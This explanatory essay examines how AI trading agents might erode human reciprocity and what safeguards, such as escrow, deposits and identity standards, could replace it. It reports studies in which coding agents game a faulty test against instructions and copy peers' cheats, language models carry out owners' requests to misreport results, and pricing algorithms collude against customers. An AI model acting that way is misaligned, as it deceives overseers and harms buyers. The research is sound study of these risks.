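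The cars with both systems provide a better test because pairs would again have earned the most by taking turns. These cars stopped first and then swerved slowly, which took more time than giving way voluntarily. When they could send messages, pairs took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% in manual cars. They also sent messages less than half as often. People apparently stopped trying to reach an arrangement with each other when the car would prevent the worst outcome anyway. Players did value such arrangements, since they were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, regardless of how much they themselves earned.

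To see whether the effect would last, Shirado and colleagues had another 15 pairs drive with automatic steering for five rounds and then switched it off. Players knew it was off, but in the remaining five rounds they gave way no more often than the researchers would have expected had it stayed on. Fifteen other pairs, who started with manual cars, gave way less often as soon as the automatic steering came on.

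This is the most direct evidence that a habit formed with software can persist after the software is gone, but it is limited. Five rounds amount to a few minutes of driving, and with so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a partial recovery. The players also kept the same partner, who had just spent five rounds not giving way. They may have been reacting to what that partner had done, and might have behaved quite differently with somebody new.

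A later experiment supports the immediate effect. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), 240 people in 120 pairs drove either physical robots or virtual cars. They communicated and reciprocated more when the setting was realistic, but automatic steering again turned their attention to their own interests and outweighed this benefit.

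Trade through AI agents could resemble driving a car with automatic braking, if the agent warns its owner about a risky deal and leaves the decision to her, or one with automatic steering, if the agent negotiates and settles everything itself. In Anthropic's market, Claude made all the concessions on price, so the employees had no chance to let a colleague have something cheaply and get a favour back later. They still had plenty of other chances to exchange favours at work, but strangers who meet only through their agents would not.

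None of these experiments had people deal with AI agents for a while and then with human strangers, which is the sequence that matters most for the norm. A researcher could randomly assign some people to trade mostly with AI agents for several weeks and others to trade only with people, then pair everyone with new partners they knew to be human. If those who had traded with agents cooperated less, the cause could not be doubt about whether a partner was human or an old partner's record. Asking people to predict their new partner's behaviour before each deal would help show whether they cooperated less because they expected less from others or because they had lost the habit. The new pairs would also need to keep trading long enough to see whether cooperation came back.

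## Do AI agents behave like the defectors in the models?

The defectors in the models cheat no matter how much they lose by it, but few AI agents do. An agent's behavior depends on its training, what its principal asks for and what it sees other agents do. The same software can cooperate almost always in one setting and never in another.

### One deal or many

In a single prisoner's dilemma, most recent language models defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and eight defected essentially every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. *CoopEval* (2026) likewise found that modern models, large and small, consistently defected in plain social dilemmas.

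Since defecting always yields more in a single game, these results mainly show that the models understand the payoffs. When *CoopEval* added mechanisms that made cooperation worthwhile, the models cooperated much more, though some mechanisms worked far better than others.

Repeating a game also affects whether models cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play a range of games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Flash, which defected in the single-round games, cooperated 57% of the time in the ten-round game. The table shows three very different patterns.

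| Model | First round | Last round | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 56% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% | 1.5% |

People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds, so Claude Opus 4.6 was more cooperative than people when nobody could retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round nine and then always defected. Such an agent might trade honestly for months and cheat on its last deal before its owner closed the account. However, the game had a known length of ten rounds, while real traders often don't know which deal will be their last.

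Only GPT-5 Nano resembles a committed defector. The other two models' overall rates partly reflect retaliation, since some of their opponents always defected. Affonso also compares the models with people, who cooperate about 37% of the time, but that figure comes from games played only once, so it isn't a fair benchmark for ten-round games.

A model's successor may behave quite differently. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 6% with GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% in a few versions. Owners who update their agents could therefore unintentionally change how honestly those agents trade. Developers have already replaced many of these models, so the size of these changes matters more than any model's score.

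### When other traders can hear about it

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether language models would develop indirect reciprocity on their own. Twelve agents took turns giving money to partners they would not meet again, and each recipient received double the amount given. Donors could see what the recipient had recently given to others. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

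Over ten such generations, donations grew among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but shrank among those running on GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation grew in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away at least 50% of their money on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't get started below some threshold, like the tipping point for tit-for-tat, but five runs are too few to establish one.

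These models are now old. The later experiments in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* used a similar donation game with eight newer models, which the researchers told to maximise their own long-run earnings. In one version, only the two partners knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient also sent everyone a message about it in one of five tones, including praise and criticism. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no fixed end.

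| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Without gossip, six of the eight models looked exactly like committed defectors, but they stopped defecting when gossip began, which a committed defector would not do. They behaved more like the rational traders in Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem, who defect because the market is anonymous. This evidence comes from a small sample, since each agent made only four decisions per run and each model had five runs.

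Gossip also worked fairly well against liars. When two agents always defected, praised each other and slandered the rest, honest agents still earned more than the liars with most models. But cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 and didn't tell the agents which meant "good".

Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) reported that models that reason step by step before answering free-ride in public goods games. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* suggests that these models respond more closely to incentives than simpler chat models do. When the number of rounds was fixed, cooperating could not benefit an agent, and the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, while some of the chat models kept helping. Reasoning models might therefore be more reliable partners than chat models in a market with good records, but more dangerous in one without them.

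Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found a similar difference among five small open models. The models played against the extortionate and generous programs that Hilbe and colleagues had tested on German students. The students cooperated 34 percentage points more with the generous programs. The three reasoning models averaged 29 points more, though one of them showed little difference. The two models trained only to follow instructions cooperated about equally with both kinds of program. One of these became more cooperative after its partner had cheated it, so it didn't act like a defector but would be easy to exploit.

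In another test, the models met a stranger with a public score between −5 and +5. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more with high scorers than with low scorers, and the other models 37 points more. When told that future partners would see their choice, the reasoning models cooperated 12 points more, and the others 4 points more. So an agent doesn't need to feel shame to behave better when observed. In private, though, the reasoning models sometimes cheated partners with a perfect score more often than those with a slightly lower one.

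Some of the selfishness came from choosing the best move for the current round alone. When Jung and colleagues reminded one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, that the best choice in a single round might not give the highest total, the gap between its cooperation with generous programs and with extortionate ones grew from 53 to 80 points. The same reminder had no effect on an instruction-following model.

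Evidence from markets, where agents agree on prices and deliver goods, is scarcer. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* simulated a market and measured how often sellers supplied high quality and how often buyers ordered customised products. Gossip left traders better off in this market too. Anthropic's market involved real goods, but the employees handed them over themselves, so it can't show whether agents would deliver to strangers.

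### Learning from profit alone

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of advice about fairness and trust, while other trading software learns only from its own earnings. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares people with Q-learning, one method that learns this way, in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

A Q-learning program keeps an estimate, Q, of what each action is worth in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

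new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + δ × best Q in the next situation).

Here α is the speed of learning, 0.15 in the main experiments, and δ is the weight on the future. For people, δ was the chance of another round, like w in the tit-for-tat model.

In one version of the game, each player earns 25 points if both defect and 40 if both cooperate, while a player who cooperates with a defector earns 12. With a discount factor of 0.75, defecting together forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.75) = 100. Suppose a program estimates the value of both actions at 100 and tries cooperating while its partner defects. With a learning rate of 0.15, its estimate for cooperation falls to 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (12 + 75), or about 98, so it goes back to defecting. If the partner had also cooperated in that round, the estimate would have risen to about 102. Two programs that begin by defecting can therefore keep defecting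 without any malice, because they both have to try cooperating in the same round by chance.

The table shows the share of cooperative choices, first for people and then for the programs. Cooperation becomes more attractive from left to right and from top to bottom.

| δ | g = 2.6, l = 1.9 | g = 0.67, l = 0.87 | g = 0.09, l = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% | 45% / 3% |
| 0.75 | 19% / 0% | 60% / under 1% | 68% / 31% |
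| 0.9 | 36% / 9% | 80% / 39% | 89% / 66% |
| 0.95 | 52% / 38% | 83% / 55% | 88% / 60% |

People cooperated more than the programs in all twelve settings, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The programs did worst where cooperation was possible but risky. In the middle column at δ = 0.75, people cooperated 60% of the time and the programs almost never, even after at least 100 million rounds of training. Programs that experimented much more cooperated slightly more than people in the two most favourable settings at δ = 0.95, but even less than the original programs in most other settings.

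People and programs also punished differently. When the rewards for cooperation were high, most people played tit-for-tat or "grim trigger", which never cooperates again after a defection. The programs often learned "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round. It punishes a defection for one round, then cooperates again once both players have defected.

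Many other programs learned to cooperate only after both players had defected. When two of these programs play each other, they alternate between both cooperating and both defecting, so they average 32.5 points a round in the middle column. A partner that always defected would exploit such a program every second round and average 37.5. Constant defection also averages 37.5 against win-stay, lose-shift, but a partner can earn 40 by cooperating with it and so has no reason to defect.

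*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* explains mathematically why such programs tend towards win-stay, lose-shift. In a donation game, learners can settle on it if the weight they put on the future exceeds c/(b − c), which is one half when b = 3 and c = 1. They can't settle on tit-for-tat, because the best reply to a tit-for-tat partner is to either always cooperate or always defect, depending on how much the learner values the future.

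Most of the programs trained with a single permanent partner, unlike strangers trading in a market. When Kasberger and colleagues moved ten programs between partners, cooperation stayed below 10% except in the two most favourable settings at δ = 0.95. Software that learns only from profit could therefore behave much like the models' constant defectors in a market where partners keep changing. But its defection would depend on the payoffs during training, so a platform that made cheating unprofitable during training could get a different result.

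### Cooperation against the customer

More cooperation is not always better. If one of two competing shops undercuts the other, it is defecting. If they cooperate by both keeping prices high, they gain at their customers' expense. Kasberger and colleagues studied cooperation between programs because earlier simulations had found that Q-learning programs learn to collude like this. In those simulations, when one program cut its price, the others' reaction pushed prices down for a while before they slowly rose again.

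*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real case in which a rental pricing algorithm engaged in unlawful price-fixing. The same patience and retaliation that keep a seller honest with a regular customer can also sustain a cartel. A buyer therefore can't infer from an agent's high cooperation score in a laboratory game that it will treat her well. She would need to know how it treats both customers and competitors.

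### What owners ask for

An agent that would deal honestly by default can still cheat on its owner's behalf. Köbis and colleagues studied this by having participants privately roll a die ten times and paying them one cent for each point they reported. Some participants reported the results themselves, and others had a machine do it. The table shows how many were fully honest.

| Who reports, and how people instruct the machine | Honest participants |
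|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| Machine, with a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| Machine, trained on example data the participant picks | about 50% |
| Machine, with a dial from accuracy to profit | about 15% |

The results were nearly the same whether people had to delegate or could choose to. Honesty was lowest where people could ask for profit without spelling out the lie. Someone writing a rule must state that a roll of two should be reported as a six, while someone turning a dial only asks for more money. Similarly, a bicycle seller who would never write "hide the crack in the frame" might tell an agent to "get the best price". Köbis and colleagues mention that the maker of a review-writing tool faced sanctions because the tool invented specific details from a user's vague guidance.

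People were more careful when they had to write out their instructions. About a quarter of the 390 participants asked for some cheating, and they asked people to cheat about as often as they asked machines. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. But people in the same role refused far more often and reported honestly instead, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions. A similar experiment on tax evasion produced the same pattern.

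An agent's lack of guilt does matter here. A dishonest owner who relies on human employees has to find some who will go along, and each of them might refuse. These models rarely resisted a dishonest owner, though they also reported honestly when people asked them to.

Warnings helped, but a general reminder about fairness did less than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the owner's instructions. A dishonest owner has no reason to add such a ban, so someone else would have to. The four models tested are dated, and newer ones may refuse dishonest owners more often. Being newer doesn't guarantee this, since Köbis and colleagues found that GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain.

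The orders to bargain hard in Anthropic's market did not have such a strong effect. An owner may find it easier to get an agent to file a false report than to haggle well, because lying takes no particular skill.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents can also pick up dishonesty from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent acted honestly if it submitted correct code anyway or reported the fault, and dishonestly if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, which its instructions forbade.

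When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's work, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to one sentence telling the agents that code passing the tests would be accepted. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

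In Vaid's experiments, the chance that an agent would cheat depended on how many others it had seen cheat, even though the gain from passing the test stayed the same. In the tit-for-tat model, by contrast, the number of defectors changes what defection earns.

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 17% | 9% |
| One | 96% | 58% | 86% |
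| Three | 100% | 68% | 94% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect. Human conditional cooperators also follow others, but usually more gradually. The agents presumably felt no resentment or unfairness, yet they still copied others. Many wrote that the method seemed permissible because it had been accepted before. Some may just have learned how to do it from the record, since most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected.

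Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 were free to choose. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

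Copying can't explain all of the cheating. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, but about 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated, so at least 15 must have done so without seeing its code. Some may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail the test. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest failures, and none did when shown an empty record.

Suppose, though, that the whole gap between 44% and 2% came from copying. Each cheat is visible to six neighbours, of whom about 4.5 are free to choose, so while cheating is rare, each cheat would lead to about 4.5 × 0.42 = 1.9 more, and cheating would spread from a single case. If half of the free agents never copied, each cheat would lead to slightly less than one more, and the spread would die out. A few defectors among patient tit-for-tat players earn less than the others, which gives nobody a reason to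 join them, but the agents who copied Vaid's cheats did not lose earnings in this way.

Some models do seem to resist cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

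Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that it had. In the networks, warnings kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

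The habit mostly faded when a fresh agent took over. Agents who had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had first worked with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. An owner may therefore be able to stop an agent's bad habit by restarting it.

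Trade resembles these tasks in several ways. A seller's agent works under rules, can profit by breaking them, and may see which of its rivals' tricks a marketplace allows. If a misleading listing stays up and sells well, other agents could treat that as permission. But the temptation to cheat may often be weaker in trade, because an honest seller can usually still make a sale, whereas honest code could never pass Vaid's faulty test. The cheating in the coding tasks also had no victim, while a cheated buyer loses money and has a reason to complain. Other agents could take her complaint as a warning if it reached them before the marketplace had paid the seller.

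## What could replace an agent's missing stake?

An AI agent may have no conscience, lasting name or property, but a marketplace can still make cheating cost someone money. It can hold back the buyer's payment, take a deposit from the agent's owner, or help the victim find someone who must compensate them. None of these measures works against every kind of cheating.

### Escrow

With escrow, a third party takes the buyer's payment and releases it to the seller once the goods arrive. If the man selling the bicycle sent nothing, he would get nothing and would lose the $50 he could have made from an honest deal. Escrow therefore works even on sellers who will never use the same name again. The traders pay a fee, and the seller has to wait for the money.

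People have used escrow for a long time. Alipay, now a very large payment service, began by holding buyers' money on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. Marketplaces could use the same method for AI agents with little change.

Escrow's main weakness is that a third party can confirm that a parcel arrived more easily than it can judge the contents. An agent could describe a cracked frame as sound, and the buyer might not find the crack until the seller has been paid. Buyers can also cheat by denying that the parcel came.

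### How large must a deposit be?

A deposit can deter cheating that comes to light after payment. The owner hands over money before the agent starts trading and loses it if the agent breaks the rules. Let G be the extra gain from cheating, q the chance that the marketplace detects and proves it, and D the deposit. Cheating costs the owner qD on average, so an owner who cares only about profit will avoid it if

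qD > G, or D > G/q.

The bicycle seller earns $50 from an honest deal and $100 if he keeps both the money and the bicycle, so G is $50. If he must also refund the buyer's $100 when caught, the deposit only has to exceed 50/q − 100. The table shows the amounts the deposit must exceed.

| Chance of detection | Deposit alone | Deposit plus refund |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $62.50 | no deposit needed |
| 25% | $200 | $100 |
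| 10% | $500 | $400 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $900 |

Mistakes make deposits more expensive. If an honest seller loses the deposit by mistake with probability f, the deposit alone has to exceed G/(q − f). With a 25% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a mistake, the threshold is $250, and an honest seller who deposits that much loses $12.50 per deal on average, a quarter of his profit. If mistakes are as common as detections, no deposit will deter cheating.

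Large owners can post smaller deposits per deal. Suppose an owner's agents have 100 deals open at once, the chance of detection is 25% and one proven cheat forfeits the whole deposit. Cheating in all 100 deals would gain $5,000, but the marketplace would almost certainly catch at least one of them, so a deposit of just over $5,000 is enough. That is about $50 per deal, while somebody selling one bicycle needs $200. If the agents all use the same trick and the marketplace either spots every case or misses every case, the saving disappears and the owner needs a deposit of $20,000.

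Landlords and car rental firms have long taken deposits from people. The Ethereum blockchain takes them from the operators of the computers that confirm its transactions, who lose part of their deposit if their software signs contradictory records. Anyone can prove such a contradiction by comparing the two signed records, but it is much harder to prove that an agent knew about a crack in a bicycle frame.

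### Tying an agent to an owner

Ratings and fines deter cheating only if the owner can't escape them with a new account. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) caps the reputational penalty at the cost of a new identity. If an agent's reputation is worth $1,000 in future business but a new account with a clean record costs $20, the prospect of a bad record deters only cheating that gains less than $20.

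In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a more durable identity for agents. Each agent would have an identifier, secured by cryptographic keys, that it could carry from one marketplace to another. A marketplace could then sign a statement that the agent had completed 500 deals, and a buyer elsewhere could check the signature. The buyer would need to trust the marketplace, but not the agent.

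However, a key doesn't show who owns the agent. Some identifiers of the same kind are disposable ones for temporary tasks, which an owner can create without registering anywhere. To stop one person from posing as many, Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that a unique human controls an account. Existing systems get this proof from people who vouch for each other or from iris scans. All users, including the honest majority, bear the burden of providing it.

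### Liability

Liability can reach more of an owner's wealth than a deposit can, and nobody has to set money aside in advance. But deciding who should pay is harder because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, the harm may come from a faulty model, bad data, a malicious instruction, an attack by another agent or an unforeseen interaction among several agents.

If only owners were liable, developers would have less reason to build models that refuse to cheat, or to add bans like the one that reduced cheating in the die-roll experiments. But if only developers were liable, owners could ask for "the best price" and ignore how their agents got it.

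When agents cause harm together, Tomašev and colleagues would treat the whole coordinated group as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. A victim would then not have to identify the agent at fault. Victims could collect compensation only if the group's members had put money into it or the law let victims claim from the owners.

Courts can already apply ordinary liability to software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But a claim over a $100 bicycle may not be worth the buyer's time and fees. Liability is more useful for large losses, or when a regulator can act on thousands of small ones.

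### Proving that an agent followed its instructions

When a deal goes wrong, an owner may claim that the agent exceeded its instructions. In a World Economic Forum article, Shikiar therefore calls for proof of who deployed an agent, limits on what it may do, and a way for the owner to withdraw the agent's authority. Google's Agent Payments Protocol offers part of this. According to Xie, it keeps signed records of what a buyer asked for and what the agent put in the cart, separate from the payment.

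Xie distinguishes proof of what the owner authorised, of which data the agent used, and of whether it applied the promised rule. A claim about a price may need all three. If each proof covers 90% of what matters at its stage, together they cover only about 73%.

Even complete proof that an agent followed its rule would not show that its price was fair. Suppose the bicycle seller's agent promises to leave the buyer 20% of what the bicycle is worth to her, and the buyer's agent insists on the same 20%. The seller's agent estimates that value at $150 and asks for $120. The buyer's agent estimates it at $140 and will pay at most $112. They fail to trade, although both sides would gain at $112. In general, if the seller promises a share η of the value and the buyer demands a share σ, they can trade only if

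(seller's estimate)/(buyer's estimate) ≤ (1 − σ)/(1 − η).

Proof that the seller's agent followed its rule can't solve this, because the agents disagree about the value. Evidence about how the seller's agent reached $150 might persuade the buyer's agent to raise its own estimate and accept $120. But the seller's estimate could still be wrong, and neither proof shows that 20% is a fair share.

Proof that an agent followed its rule can still help both sides. In one of Xie's numerical examples, the buyer demands at least 25% of the estimated value when she can't verify the seller's promise to show restraint, and 5% when she can. Once she relaxes her demand, the seller does better by keeping the promise. Excluding the cost of verification, the seller's payoff rises by about 29%, including the value of a better relationship, and the buyer's more than doubles. Xie chose the numbers to show that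 this outcome is possible, and has no market data on how common it would be.

Sellers may buy too little verification because others receive part of the benefit. Suppose a certificate costs a seller $5, brings him $3 in extra profit, saves the buyer $4 in checking and saves others $1 in future trades. It is worth $8 in total, but the seller won't pay $5 to gain $3. Sellers may also buy too much verification. If a $5 certificate persuades a buyer to pay $10 more for a bicycle she would have bought anyway, the seller gains $5, the buyer loses $10 and the certificate has produced nothing of value. Subsidies should therefore go only to verification that saves buyers from checking or prevents good deals from failing.

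### Why people may stop checking

Proof deters cheating only if somebody checks it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that checking AI systems' work can become a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone benefits when people check, because fewer errors spread, but each person saves effort by accepting the output and relying on others to check. As a system proves mostly reliable, people who care most about speed check less and take longer to notice errors.

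Hila expects careful people to come under pressure too, because they fall behind once most others have stopped checking. In the model, the benefit of delegating is the quality of the result divided by the effort, plus a bonus for doing what others do, which grows as more people delegate. If accumulated errors lower quality from 8 to 5 while effort stays at 2, quality divided by effort falls from 4 to 2.5. But if the bonus rises from 0 to 2 over the same period, delegating still looks better than before, at 4.5 instead of 4.

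This is a conceptual model of people who use AI for their own work, and Hila doesn't test it on traders. But the same temptation arises easily in trade. If checking a seller's proof takes $1 worth of a buyer's time and accepting a false one would cost her $100, checking pays only if more than 1% of proofs are false. Once honest sellers bring the rate below that, buyers stop checking, and forging proofs becomes profitable again. Software can check a signature almost for free, but somebody still has to check whether the signed statement is true.

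Hila proposes that institutions require disclosure, carry out audits and impose penalties. A marketplace could inspect a random sample of deals and charge all traders a small fee, so nobody would gain by leaving the checking to others. The fee would have to continue even when the audits found almost nothing.

### Separate markets for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues consider keeping AI agents partly apart from the human economy in a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside affect the economy outside, and vice versa. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge unless people deliberately design something else.

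One worry is that a failure among AI agents could spread to human markets before anyone could react. Automated trading apparently caused a similar failure in the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices suddenly collapsed. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, might contain the damage. Automated monitors would flag suspected fraud, and a second layer of software could freeze accounts or payments while it collected evidence. Human experts would decide only the hardest cases.

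They don't recommend the same degree of separation for every sector. Some high-risk sectors might require agents to prove themselves in a sealed market first, while low-risk sectors might not. A completely sealed market would be useless, because agents in it couldn't buy anything for people. No single company or government can choose how permeable the boundary is, since that depends on what everyone else allows.

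Moving AI agents into a separate market could protect reciprocity between people if those agents always defect, but would weaken it if they reciprocate. Owners would still bear any losses their agents made there.

An agent market could also be very unequal, since stronger agents negotiate better deals. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. They concede that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly. They recommend small trials first, for example with a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

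### What exists at the end of 2026

Most work on standards concerns identity and consent, and it is unfinished. The FIDO Alliance has a working group on authenticating agents, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and a payments group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa. Google has contributed its payments protocol and Mastercard a related framework called Verifiable Intent, but the alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes these as starting points that the group will evaluate and develop further.

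EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for feedback. The framework is meant to let merchants, banks and card networks see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, information they don't routinely exchange today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

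The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a concept paper for a possible project. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would study logs that trace an agent's action back to the person who gave it permission. In *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST offers a summary of the comments it received and still asks for views on the project's scope, feasibility and value.

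These standards would help most with agents that spend money without permission, and less with dishonest owners, since a seller can properly authorise an agent that then misdescribes a bicycle on his behalf.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on that harder problem through *Scaling Trust*, a programme with nearly £50 million to help AI agents coordinate, negotiate and verify securely for people. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of £100,000 to £3 million for open-source tools and basic research. The programme also includes an Arena, a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, and others will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. ARIA had planned to launch the Arena in the third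 quarter of 2026 but now expects it to open in early 2027, so it has no results yet.

### Privacy, small traders and power

A permanent identity lets others follow everything an agent buys and learn a lot about its owner. Tomašev and colleagues propose zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, an agent could prove it had enough money for a purchase without revealing its full budget. They also suggest making an agent's deals impossible to link, but that would undermine reputation, which depends on linking them. A better compromise might be for an agent to prove only that its owner had no unresolved breaches. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime pseudonyms would be another.

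Deposits and technical requirements could exclude small traders. The bicycle seller may not have $200 to spare, and he can't follow every new standard. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) describes another one that Meta, Sierra, Walmart, Stripe and others are developing. According to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), no single protocol is likely to win. A marketplace could handle the technology for its sellers and let them share a deposit, as members of a mutual insurer share risk. Members would then need a way to keep cheats out of the pool. Escrow is easier on small sellers, who only have to wait for their money.

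Whoever keeps the records gains power over everyone who needs a good record. A large platform could favour its own agents or lock out those of rivals, as Amazon already does. Several of the firms that lead the standards work also sell AI agents or payment services. The usual proposed remedy is open standards that let traders take their records elsewhere, with many organisations able to issue credentials. This would help only if buyers accepted credentials from smaller issuers. If nearly everyone trusted only two or three large companies, those companies would have much the same power under an open standard. Traders would also need a right to appeal against false entries.

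### When enforcement replaces goodwill

Formal enforcement can also make people less willing to cooperate voluntarily. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied Israeli day-care centres that introduced a small fine for parents who collected children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have started treating lateness as a service they could buy.

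In *Detrimental Effects of Sanctions on Human Altruism*, Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) ran a trust game in which some first players could threaten to fine a partner who returned too little. Partners returned less under this threat. They returned the most when the first player could have threatened a fine but chose not to.

Enforcement can still be worthwhile despite these results. The day-care fine was small, and a large deposit might deter cheating even if it destroyed some goodwill. In the Zurich public goods games, players contributed much more when others could punish them. An AI agent has no goodwill of its own to lose, so the danger is that penalties could erode the goodwill of owners and of people who trade with agents. Marketplaces could reduce this danger by reserving penalties for serious breaches and letting people with good records trade without a deposit.

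Secured trade could protect the norm of honest dealing, because a buyer who gets her money back from a dishonest agent has less reason to distrust the next seller. But she learns little about whether sellers would be honest without escrow. Traders might also stop making their own arrangements with each other, as players did in the self-steering cars.

For payment and delivery, escrow would therefore largely replace the norm. The seller would post the bicycle because he wanted his money, whatever he thought he owed the buyer. The norm would still matter for conduct that is hard to enforce, such as packing the bicycle carefully or mentioning a crack that nobody would trace back to him. If AI agents handle those choices too, people will have few occasions left to practise the norm. The evidence from the day-care centres suggests the old habits might not come back if a marketplace later dropped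 escrow to save money.
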